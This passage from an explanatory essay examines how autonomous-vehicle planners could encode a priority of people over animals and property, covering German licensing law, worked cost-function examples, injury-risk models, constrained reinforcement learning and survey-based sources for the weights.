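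American law has offered even less guidance. Arizona's 2021 statute, for instance, requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces the risk of a crash, if its system fails. The statute doesn't rank the harms a crash might cause.

### What a manufacturer has to show

In Germany, the manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating licence. Under the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the application must include a declaration that the car meets the functional requirements and the duties in section 3(8). The application also includes a safety concept, a description of how the system works, an operating manual, an IT security concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA examines these documents and can demand more information. It then chooses scenarios from the manufacturer's catalogue and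 tests the car on real roads, on a test track and in simulation.

The tests are demanding where people are concerned. The car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses at up to 7 km/h or a cyclist who crosses at up to 25 km/h, over its whole range of speeds. For vehicles that cut in ahead, the ordinance even specifies when it no longer expects the car to avoid a collision. Suppose the driverless car is closing in on the other vehicle at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The calculation is:

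13.9 ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.25 ≈ 1.41 seconds

The 0.25 seconds allow time for the system to react and the brakes to build up force. If the other vehicle cuts in with more than 1.41 seconds left before impact, the driverless car must avoid the collision. With less time, it must brake to lose as much speed as possible, and it may not swerve if that would endanger somebody else.

A shuttle bus with standing passengers gets 3.05 seconds because it is only expected to brake at 2.4 metres per second squared. Harder braking could throw the passengers to the floor. So passenger safety already limits how sharply the vehicle has to brake for people outside it.

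The ordinance's pass criteria cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and give no comparable figure for a dog. Under the ordinance, every relevant requirement must be checked at least in simulation, which read literally includes detecting animals and weighing the risks to them. But a choice between hitting a dog and hitting a parked car, or between hitting a parked car and injuring a pedestrian's wrist, would be tested only if the manufacturer put it in the catalogue and the KBA picked it. Neither choice has a published pass mark. For requirements that authorities could not yet test, the German federal government was willing to accept the manufacturer's declaration for a transitional period.

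The KBA may grant a licence only if the car impairs neither the safety nor the "ease" of road traffic, and it must revoke the licence if the car later impairs either. A car that stopped for every shadow in case it was a child could fail this test. German law therefore limits how much practicality a manufacturer can give up for caution, though again it sets no numerical threshold.

Germany may soon rely less on its own checks before approval. The German government's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, proposed accepting an EU type approval in place of the German licence. The bill did not change section 1e(2), so a car with EU approval would still have to give human life the highest priority. But under the bill's wording, the Federal Motor Transport Authority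 (KBA) would no longer have to check first that the car detects animals and weighs risks as section 3(8) requires.

The car must store data when it has an accident or a near miss, or when it swerves unexpectedly, and the authorities can ask for this data after a crash. The data includes the car's position, speed, acceleration and software version, but not the trajectories that the planner rejected or how the perception system labelled an obstacle such as a dog. An investigator could therefore establish from these records that the car swerved, but not what it swerved to avoid. The investigator could learn more from the planner's code, and the ordinance lets the KBA demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. If the cost function is hand-written, an inspector could then compare the weight on a pedestrian with the weight on a parked car.

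## How can the preference be written as a cost function?

A cost function that puts people before animals and property needs a term for each of them. The simplest version adds up the harms a trajectory might do, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the usual costs of slow or uncomfortable driving:

J = w_H · R_H + w_A · R_A + w_P · R_P + w_T · T + w_C · C

R_H is the risk of human injury, R_A is the risk of killing an animal, and R_P is the expected damage to property. T is the cost to mobility, such as lost time, and C is the discomfort of the passengers. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) lists common formulas for T and C. One mobility formula sums the squared difference between the desired and actual speed over the trajectory. A comfort formula does the same with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Because jerk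 is squared, one violent jolt adds more to the cost than several mild ones.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all five doesn't change how the options rank. A programmer can therefore set w_H to 1 and express the other weights relative to it. If w_A is 0.02, the certain death of a dog counts as much as a 2 percent chance of seriously injuring a person, so fifty dead dogs count as much as one serious injury.

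### Brake, hit the parked car, or steer towards the pedestrian

Suppose the dog has run into the road and the planner has three options, with these invented estimates:

| Option | Risk of serious injury | Risk of killing the dog | Expected property damage (units of €10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hit the parked car | 0.010 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Steer towards the pedestrian | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

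If we leave out time and comfort for now and give animals and property the same weight, w, braking has a cost of 0.001 + w, hitting the parked car has a cost of 0.010 + 0.8w, and steering towards the pedestrian has a cost of 0.025. Braking has the lowest cost as long as w is below 0.024. Above that, the car steers towards the pedestrian.

This threshold is surprisingly low. At 0.025, a serious injury counts as much as forty dead dogs, but the car would still endanger the pedestrian because the dog's death is almost certain and her injury is unlikely. A programmer could easily think that this value puts people first by a wide margin.

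Equal weights also make a dog's life worth exactly €10,000 of damage, although the German commission ranked highly developed animals above simple property damage. Separate weights of 0.02 for animals and 0.001 for property fix that, but they cause a different problem:

| Option | Cost with both weights at 0.02 | Cost with both weights at 0.03 | Cost with animals at 0.02, property at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
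| Brake in lane | **0.0210** | 0.0310 | 0.0191 |
| Hit the parked car | 0.0260 | 0.0340 | **0.0108** |
| Steer towards the pedestrian | 0.0250 | **0.0250** | 0.0250 |

With the separate weights, the car hits the parked car, which raises the risk of serious injury from 0.001 to 0.010 compared with braking. Over a thousand such encounters, it would save about 900 dogs and seriously injure nine more people. The commission preferred hitting the parked car only if nobody gets hurt, so on a strict reading these weights break rule 7. The car goes back to braking in its lane if the animal weight drops below about 0.0108, which counts one serious injury as equal to 93 dogs. Other estimates would change that threshold.

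A comfort term can also change which option has the lowest cost. Suppose emergency braking and hitting the parked car each add 0.015 for discomfort, while steering gently towards the pedestrian adds nothing. With the separate weights, the costs become 0.0341 for braking, 0.0258 for hitting the parked car and 0.0250 for steering towards the pedestrian, so the car endangers the pedestrian to keep its passengers comfortable. A planner therefore has to drop the comfort and mobility terms in an emergency, or make them very small.

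### Estimating injuries before they happen

A real planner has to calculate the numbers in the first column. In the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2023 (preprint 2022), for example, a neural network predicts where each road user will be over the next two seconds. Each prediction is a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on the most likely position. The planner calculates the probability of a collision at each moment as the share of that distribution that overlaps the car's own outline.

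It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party. The first step is the change in speed that road user A would suffer in a collision with road user B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which the two parties approach each other, and the fraction gives A's share of the change in speed. The lighter party gets the larger share. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5.

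The second step turns the speed change into a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. With invented coefficients of 5 for c₀, 0.3 for c₁ and 0 for c_area, the pedestrian above has a 10.5 percent chance of serious injury, which falls to 2.7 percent at half the speed. The planner multiplies H by the collision probability at each moment and keeps the highest result as that person's risk.

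The records also contained a bias that the planner should not copy. Geisslinger explains that a crash into the driver's side looked worse than one into the passenger's side because somebody is always in the driver's seat, so he made the two sides equal.

A scale built on serious injury is narrower than rule 7, which covers any personal injury. A pedestrian who is sure to get a sore arm has almost no chance of a grade 3 injury, so her risk on this scale is close to zero. If property damage has any weight in the cost function, a planner using this scale might brush against her to save the antique glass.

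Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, built a different model for a car that must hit either pedestrians or a rigid barrier. They estimate injury severity from impact speed for the pedestrians, and from how far the front of the car crumples for the people inside. They calculate the crumpling by treating the front as a spring. They count the danger to the people inside as low up to 0.59 metres, which is how far their example car, a Toyota Yaris, can crumple before the crash reaches the passenger cell. Another formula converts both measures to a common cost.

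In one of the paper's simulations, a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts to brake 10 metres before an obstacle and still hits it at 17.3 metres per second. Late braking achieves little at that speed, so the choice of what to hit matters a great deal. The paper also cites a British study of 108 pedestrian collisions in which a third of the severe injuries happened at impact speeds below 30 km/h, so a planner that treats slow impacts as harmless will sometimes badly underestimate injuries.

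Both models can use only what the car can sense. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that the car has no information about how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting, or whether they are wearing seat belts. In the example, the figure of 0.010 for hitting the parked car depends heavily on whether somebody is in it.

### Combining the risks to several people

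The injury model produces a separate risk for each person, and the planner has to combine them into one cost. Geisslinger and colleagues use four principles:

- **Bayes** (J_B) is the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality** (J_E) is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **Maximin** (J_M) is based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility** (J_R) gives a discount on the risk to people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

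The correct formula, from Geisslinger's dissertation, is:

J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − (w_B / n) · J_R

where n is the number of road users. The 2022 preprint misprints the last term as w_B · J_B. That would cancel the first term and remove the average risk from the formula altogether. The text around the formula makes clear that the last term should contain J_R.

Replacing J_B with J_R isn't enough, because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. Suppose ten people are nearby and one of them, a jaywalker, gets a discount of one half. The average includes only one tenth of her risk, so subtracting half of her risk makes her contribution negative. The car would then lower its cost by putting her in more danger. Dividing J_R by n reduces the discount to half of one tenth, so her risk always adds to the cost.

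The planner combines several principles because each produces absurd results when used alone. In one of Geisslinger's examples, under the equality principle, certain harm of the greatest possible severity to two people is better than a 10 percent chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option exposes both people to the same risk.

For the same reason, an engineer can't include the dog by listing it as one more road user. If the car brakes in its lane, the dog's risk is 0.9 and the pedestrian's is close to zero, so the equality term adds a large penalty. Steering towards the pedestrian would reduce the penalty by making the two risks more equal. Animals therefore need a separate term with its own weight.

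### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared an "ethical" planner, which gave its principles equal weights, with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to the car and a standard planner that did not consider risk.

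Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the hundred highest for each planner and group of road users. Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did but put other people at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

In the simulated crashes, the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a cost function can shift *estimated* risk away from vulnerable people, but much weaker evidence that fewer of them would be hurt.

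Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The scenarios were unusually hard. According to Geisslinger's dissertation, the winning programs in a 2023 competition on CommonRoad solved only 36 to 50 percent of them. As of February 2023, the planner had run only in simulation, and the Technical University of Munich planned to try it on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

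The dissertation also tested three of the principles separately. The Bayes principle produced the least total harm. The equality principle led to much less harm to pedestrians and cyclists but more to the car. Maximin produced the highest risks for every group, probably because it ignores how likely a harm is. Only the weights differed between these tests, which suggests that they control who bears the risk.

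Critics of the planner include Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), who published a reply titled *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports objections from the debate that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. It adds its own objection that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. For example, a driver with the automated car in her blind spot knows much less than the car does about what it will do.

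The alternative planner in that paper estimates how predictable the car's movements are to each of the other road users. In 683 simulated scenarios, a version that averaged the car's risk and everyone else's put 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk on the car than a version that considered only the car, but it cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A version that considered only the other road users had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. Putting people before property doesn't settle how to divide risk between people inside and outside the car. That division matters in the dog example, where hitting the parked car mostly endangers the passengers.

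### A formula without animals or property

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left property damage out of their harm model, writing that personal injury must "clearly" have priority. In his dissertation, Geisslinger bases this priority on the German commission's ranking of people above animals and property. In 2021, he and colleagues had also argued that pricing human life to weigh it against material damage would violate human dignity under German law.

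In the resulting formula, w_A and w_P are both zero. The three costs in the dog example are then just the injury risks of 0.001, 0.010 and 0.025, so the car brakes in its lane. This is the strictest form of rule 7, since no amount of damage can outweigh even the smallest risk to a person.

However, the formula treats a dog and a lamp post the same. If the car must hit either a dog or an empty bin, and neither collision would hurt a person, both options cost zero. The commission wanted the car to spare the dog in such a case, but this planner can't rank that option higher.

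In ordinary driving, a dog might still get some protection from the planner's validity levels. Geisslinger's diagram ranks these from worst to best: physically impossible, planned collision, too much risk, and valid. If the collision check includes animals, the car will avoid a dog whenever it has a valid path. But when it has none, a path that is certain to hit the dog ranks below one that puts a pedestrian at too much risk but is not on course to hit her, so the planner would endanger the pedestrian before comparing any costs. Leaving animals out of the check would be no better, because nothing would then make the car stop for a dog on an empty road.

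A separate collision check for people and a very small animal weight would avoid both problems. With w_A at 0.0001, a 90 percent chance of killing the dog adds 0.00009 to the cost. The dog would affect the choice only when the risks to people differ by less than 9 in 100,000. An even smaller weight for property would give the dog priority over the bin.

### Teaching the preference to a neural network

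A system that learns to drive from data may have no formula for an engineer to edit, so it has to learn the preference during training. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and learns from numerical rewards. Their program earned 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. It also earned smaller rewards for making progress and keeping to the desired speed, and was penalized for jerky driving.

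A program trained on these rewards alone would learn a poor version of rule 7. It would lose 10 points if it were sure to hit a vehicle, but an average of 9 if it had a 60 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian, so it would score better by risking the pedestrian. Driving off the road, which might damage only the car, carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian.

Li and Okhrin therefore added a limit on risk. They calculated a separate cost from the injury model and three of the principles that Geisslinger and colleagues had used (Bayes, equality and maximin). Training then looks for the driving policy π that earns the most reward, J(π), while keeping its expected total cost, D(π), at or below a limit η. It does this by maximising:

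J(π) − λ · (D(π) − η)

The multiplier λ works like a weight on risk, but training sets its value. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is safely below it. The programmer chooses only η, for which Li and Okhrin tried 1.0, 0.75 and 0.6.

The program was trained on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested on 75 new ones. With the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for a program trained on the rewards alone. The risk to the car fell as well, from 0.082 to 0.029. The results varied a lot, though, and there were few test scenes.

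Li and Okhrin found that limiting the risk cost worked better than subtracting it from the reward as a penalty only when the program also used a special training technique. With the penalty, the risk to others was 0.158, more than twice as high as with the limit and the technique together. With the limit but without the technique, it was 0.165. The technique replays the experiences from which the program still has most to learn. This matters because the risk cost is close to zero almost all the time, so the program rarely sees the events it most needs to learn from.

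This would be an even bigger obstacle with animals, since dogs seldom run in front of cars. Neither the rewards nor the risk cost in this experiment includes a term for animals. An engineer who wanted the program to spare dogs would have to add a penalty for hitting them and simulate enough encounters for the program to learn from.

Some newer systems learn first by imitating human drivers and then from rewards. The preference enters at both stages, starting with the choice of drivers to imitate. Many drivers swerve for animals by reflex, and a network that copies them may learn to swerve even where braking would be safer for people, though not for the animal. In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues repeated a general warning that a car that learns by watching people learns what is common, which may differ from what is ethical.

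### What an inspector loses

An inspector who finds an animal weight of 0.02 in a hand-written formula can work out that the self-driving car will hit the parked car, decide this is too dangerous, and have the weight lowered to 0.01. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, considers this a major advantage of explicit weights. After a crash, investigators can retrace the car's calculation and adjust it.

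He reproduces a table from a Google patent that assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle, and 10 to losing the view from a camera. Multiplying each magnitude by its probability in the table gives the same result for a 10 percent chance of losing the camera's view as for a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. The figures are only examples, but anyone who thinks they are wrong can point to the number that should change.

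A trained network has no such number, because its behaviour comes from many parameters, none of which stands for a dog or a pedestrian. The numbers used in training are a poor substitute. In Li and Okhrin's experiment, three versions of the program were trained with the same rewards, risk cost and limit of 0.6, yet the risk to others ranged from 0.071 to 0.213. An inspector who read only these settings could not have told the versions apart.

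The inspector would have to estimate the weights by experiment instead. She could simulate the dog example thousands of times, raising the danger to the pedestrian a little each time, and record the point at which the car changes its choice. That would show roughly how the car weighs harm to a dog against injury to a person, but only in scenes like the ones she tested. Correcting that weighting would mean retraining the network, which could change its behaviour in other situations.

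Explicit weights don't make the whole calculation visible. In the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, the weights are readable, but they multiply collision probabilities from a neural network. An inspector could see how much the pedestrian's risk counted, but not why the network estimated the probability of a collision at 0.025 rather than 0.25.

Some philosophers have concluded that explicit moral rules are of little use for learned systems. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts this objection as decisive against programs meant to calculate the right action in a dilemma from a set of rules. But a moral principle can also be a standard for judging what a car does, however the car reaches its decisions. Engineers could use rule 7 this way to choose penalties, pick training scenes and set pass marks for tests. This seems the most realistic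 role for the rule in a learned system, though it makes the quality of the tests much more important.

### Are these collisions too rare to matter?

Few drivers ever have to choose whether to hit a dog, a parked car or a pedestrian, and automated cars may face that choice even less often. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Keeling discusses, doubts that they will face it at all, because a car going slowly enough to be steered toward one or another can usually avoid hitting any of them, and a car going too fast for that will often be too hard to control.

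Keeling answers that imaginary cases can be useful even if they never happen. No real gas fits the ideal gas law perfectly, but the law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. In the same way, a simplified dilemma can show which features of an action matter morally. This is a good defence of thinking about dilemmas, but it doesn't show that the weights make any difference on the road.

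Goodall argues that every decision about where to drive within a lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian or how closely to follow another car carries some risk of a crash. When software makes these decisions the same way on every trip, small differences in risk add up to real crashes. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the example in 2021 of a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving away from the lorry makes the passengers safer and the cyclist less safe. The car has to drive somewhere in the lane, so the weights in its cost function affect the cyclist's risk even if nothing goes wrong.

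Li and Okhrin tested their program in a similar situation, with the car behind a cyclist on a two-way road and a queue of oncoming traffic. The version trained on the rewards alone tried to squeeze past. So did two versions with the risk limit, one without the replay technique and the other without a memory of the previous moments. Only the full version, with all three, stayed behind the cyclist, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking cyclists.

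The weights also affect how the car treats animals in ordinary driving. Suppose a dog is standing off its lead beside an otherwise empty 100-metre stretch of road. The car takes 7.2 seconds to pass at 50 km/h and 12 seconds at 30 km/h, and the chance of killing the dog is 100 in a million at the higher speed and 20 in a million at the lower one. With w_A at 0.02, slowing down lowers the cost function by 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 millionths. If each second of travel adds 0.1 millionths, the extra 4.8 seconds add 0.48 millionths, so the car slows down. With w_A at 0.001, the reduction is only 0.08 millionths, so the car keeps its speed.

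Slowing down here adds a few seconds to the trip and endangers nobody, so it doesn't violate rule 7. Giving animals a weight in the cost function could well save more of them in situations like this than in unavoidable collisions, because such situations are far more common.

But the weight of 0.02 that makes the car slow down for this dog also made it hit the parked car in the earlier emergency, at ten times the risk of injury. A programmer can avoid this by dividing both the animal weight and the cost of a second by ten. Their ratio stays the same, so the car still slows down for the dog. In the emergency, braking in lane now costs 0.0029 and hitting the parked car 0.0108, so the car brakes. However, time now counts for only a tenth as much against human injury, so the car will also slow down for much smaller risks to people.

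## Where could the weights come from?

The dog example used invented weights, and an engineer building a real car would need better ones. She could watch what people do when they have to hit something, ask people what a car should do, or borrow the monetary values governments use to decide whether a safer junction is worth building.

### Choices in a virtual car

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues had 105 people drive a simulated car. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane. The car had no brakes, and the driver chose which obstacle to hit by changing lanes with the arrow keys. The 17 obstacles included people, animals and inanimate objects, some of them in groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Drivers had four seconds to decide in the slow trials and one second in the fast ones.

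The researchers then gave each obstacle a single number, its "value of life", and checked how well these numbers predicted what drivers would spare. For obstacles i and j with values ω_i and ω_j, and leaving out small corrections for the lanes, the formula is:

P(spare i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ω_i − ω_j))

Equal values give each side a 50 percent chance of being spared. The slow trials produced a value of 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference is 0.64, so the boy has a 65.5 percent chance of being spared.

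A model that gave each obstacle its own number predicted 91.64 percent of choices in the slow trials and 80.75 percent in the fast ones. A cruder model, which gave every obstacle in the same category the same number, reached 91.20 percent in the slow trials. Nearly all the accuracy therefore comes from the order of the categories, with people above animals and animals above objects. This supports the German commission's ranking but provides little evidence about the finer values.

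Sütfeld and colleagues excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model in more than half of their trials. Including them would probably have lowered the 91 percent figure by a point or two. Most of the participants were students or visitors to a philosophy conference.

Time pressure mainly produced mistakes. When one lane was empty, drivers still hit the obstacle in the other lane in 2.8 percent of slow trials and 12 percent of fast ones. The researchers see this as a reason to leave such decisions to software, since real emergencies often allow less than a second. It's a good reason, but a programmer can't use it to work out what the software should choose.

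### Why these values are not exchange rates

The formula depends only on the difference between two values, so their ratios are not meaningful as weights. Used as weights, the values would make a boy count as 2.76 ÷ 2.12 = 1.3 men. Adding 10 to every value would lower that ratio to 1.05 without changing any of the predictions.

A more basic problem is that the values measure how reliably people choose, not how much more they care. Suppose that 99 out of 100 drivers spare a person rather than a dog. Under the formula, the gap between the two values is then ln 99, or about 4.6. This doesn't make a person worth 99 dogs, because nobody had to choose between a person and 99 dogs. A driver who would sacrifice a person to save two dogs and a driver who wouldn't do it to save a million would both spare the person when there is only one dog.

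The fast trials show the same thing. The range of values was half as wide as in the slow trials, which would shrink a gap of 4.6 to 2.3 and lower the chance of sparing the person from 99 to 91 percent. This is probably because hurried drivers pressed the wrong key more often. If the values were exchange rates, the narrower range would mean that a person became worth far fewer dogs when the driver was in a hurry.

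Sütfeld and colleagues mention a case very close to the dog example, in which a car must either almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5 percent risk of injuring a person. They suggest using value-of-life models for such cases. However, every collision in their experiment was certain, so their values can't be used to decide this case, and they leave the effect of differing probabilities to later research.

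Enlarging one group until people switch is one way to get closer to an exchange rate. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, did this with human figures only, analysing 4,000 virtual-reality trials by 189 people. When the choice was between hitting one adult and hitting two, only seven of the 189 hit the two. In another test, drivers could save a group by driving off a cliff themselves. In the best-fitting model, the threshold for doing so consistently was between four and five other people.

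The same test with a growing number of dogs would have produced an exchange rate between dogs and people. That rate would still need careful interpretation, because a few participants said afterwards that the car, at 36 km/h, was too slow to kill anyone. One of them therefore drove into the group, expecting to cause only injuries.

*Ethische Fragen künstlicher intelligenter Systeme am Beispiel von autonomen Fahrzeugen*, a set of slides by König, who co-authored both experiments, reports that drivers almost always spared people over animals, but that adding an animal to one side of a choice between two people changed whom they hit. A cost function with even a tiny animal weight would do the same. If two pedestrians are at equal risk and one has a dog, the car will steer towards the one without. Rule 7 doesn't forbid this, but this steering makes pedestrians without dogs slightly less safe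 than those with them, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's condition that programming should lower everyone's risk equally.

### Forty million answers

Asking people written questions is much cheaper than putting them in a simulator, and the answers may be similar. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written questions about traffic dilemmas and found only minor shifts in people's choices.

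The largest survey is the Moral Machine, an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 crashes in which the car could stay on course or swerve, and the player clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including species, age, number of victims, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

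For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. Being young instead of old, for example, raised the chance by 49 percentage points. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They concluded that the preference for humans over pets agrees clearly with rule 7.

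The strength of this preference varied between countries. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. People in the "Southern" cluster, which includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, favoured humans over pets much less strongly than people in the other two. The players had also chosen to take part, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

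Some respondents also disagreed with the commission about the value of human life. In the ranking of individual characters, the dog came above the criminal. A planner that copied these answers would have to run over some people to save dogs, which rule 7 forbids.

A smaller experiment with 34 participants, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, also found a preference for humans over pets. Relative to the variation between participants, this preference was about a fifth as strong as the preference for saving more lives.

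The Moral Machine can support a ranking of lives, but it offers little help in weighing a sprained wrist or a small chance of injury. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected that choice.

Researchers still build on the Moral Machine data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) turns each country's answers into 24 weights using the same kind of formula as the one for the boy and the man, so the weights have the same limitation. The paper then counts a country as approving a policy if the two agree on more than half of the dilemmas about which the country has a strong opinion. This bar is low enough that a policy could pass while contradicting the country in almost half of those dilemmas,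 including every one that involves an animal.

### When people can refuse to choose

Most of these experiments force a choice between two victims. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman consider this an important flaw, because many people prefer to treat everyone equally when they have that option. In three experiments by Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) on saving one life or many, participants strongly supported a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians the same 50 percent chance of survival, and they still did when the researchers offered other probabilities.

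This weakens the case for programming cars to save the larger group, but it has little bearing on rule 7, because someone can favor a coin toss between two people without favoring one between a person and a dog.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. A planner that gave animals a very small weight would do the same in the dog example. If the preference is widespread, people may care less about the exact weights than about being able to predict what the car will do.

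### A survey built around a planner

Geisslinger designed a survey whose answers his planner could use directly. Each of its nine questions offered two options, and each option listed a probability of collision and a level of harm between 0 and 1 for each of two people. He wanted to find the weights for three of his principles: Bayes (the average risk), equality (the differences in risk) and maximin (the greatest possible harm).

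Each answer narrows down the weights. In one question, option A had a Bayes cost 0.4 higher than option B and a maximin cost 0.4 lower, while their equality costs were the same. Anyone who chose A must think its total cost is lower:

0.4 · w_B − 0.4 · w_M < 0

So this person gives maximin more weight than Bayes. Nine such inequalities leave a small region of possible weights, and the method uses the centre of that region. If the answers contradict one another, it uses the weights that violate the inequalities least.

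Geisslinger kept the 247 of 273 participants who had spent at least two seconds on every question. Their average weights were 53.5 percent for Bayes, 34.7 percent for maximin and 11.7 percent for equality. Some set of weights fitted all nine answers for 80.6 percent of participants, compared with about 7 percent for random answers. This is good evidence that the three principles capture something about how people think about risk.

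The study is weaker evidence for the averages themselves. Four-fifths of the participants were men, most were German and many were in their twenties. Participants' weights for maximin ranged over about 85 percentage points, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. In his 2,000 simulated scenarios, a planner with the average weights caused about 2 percent more total harm than one that used only the Bayes principle, but about 5 percent less harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

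The survey left out animals and property, but its method would work for them too. Suppose one option has a 90 percent chance of killing a dog, and the other has a probability p of seriously injuring a pedestrian. With the weight on human injury set to 1, someone who prefers to hit the dog must have an animal weight below p ÷ 0.9. Repeating the question with smaller values of p would show where the person switches to risking the pedestrian. A switch at 1 percent gives an animal weight of about 0.011, which makes killing 90 dogs equivalent to one serious human injury. An engineer could put this weight directly into the cost function because it is an exchange rate, unlike a value of life from the driving simulator.

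### What an injury costs

Governments already put a price on preventing injuries, because they have to decide which safety measures to pay for. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. The figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,320 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department values injuries as fractions of this amount:

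| Outcome for one person | Fraction of the value of a life | Value | Equivalent number of $10,000 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 0.003 | $39,600 | 4 |
| Serious injury | 0.105 | $1,386,000 | 139 |
| Death | 1 | $13,200,000 | 1,320 |

If a serious injury has a weight of 1, each $10,000 of damage has a weight of 1 ÷ 139, or about 0.007, which is seven times the lower property weight in the dog example. A planner using this weight would violate Rule 7 in two ways. It would accept a 0.7 percent chance of seriously injuring somebody to avoid a certain $10,000 repair, and it would brush against a pedestrian to save the antique glass, since a minor injury is valued at less than $40,000 and the glass is worth millions.

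These values are better suited to setting a public budget than to deciding what a car should do in a crash. A government can use money it saves on one junction to make another safer, so a limit on spending per injury can prevent more injuries overall. A car owner who saves on a repair doesn't normally spend the money on road safety.

The table also has no row for a dog, and a dog's purchase price would be a poor substitute. If the dog cost $1,000, the car would run it over to avoid a $2,000 dent, which would reverse the commission's ranking.

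### Does a popular preference justify a weight?

The Moral Machine's players wanted cars to spare the young, and the drivers in Faulhaber's experiment spared children over adults and adults over old people. Rule 9 forbids both. If popularity were enough to justify putting people before dogs, it would also justify putting children before pensioners. An engineer who accepts the first preference but rejects the second must have a justification for the first other than popularity.

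Faulhaber and colleagues themselves warn that copying human behaviour may commit the naturalistic fallacy, by inferring what a car should do from what people do. Drivers in their study also readily steered onto the pavement to save a larger group, although rule 9 forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. The same objection applies to money values, since they too come from what people prefer.

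People may not want a machine to drive the way humans do. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies in which people judged humans and AI systems differently for the same behaviour. Asking people in a survey what a car should do avoids this problem, but the objection about justification still applies.

The usual reply is that somebody has to choose the numbers. A planner that leaves animals out of its formula is giving them a weight of zero. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts for *‘That’s just weird’*, and the experts broadly thought that humans will ultimately be responsible for how these cars behave in a collision. Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences shouldn't be the main authority on ethical policy, but argue that people won't buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable.

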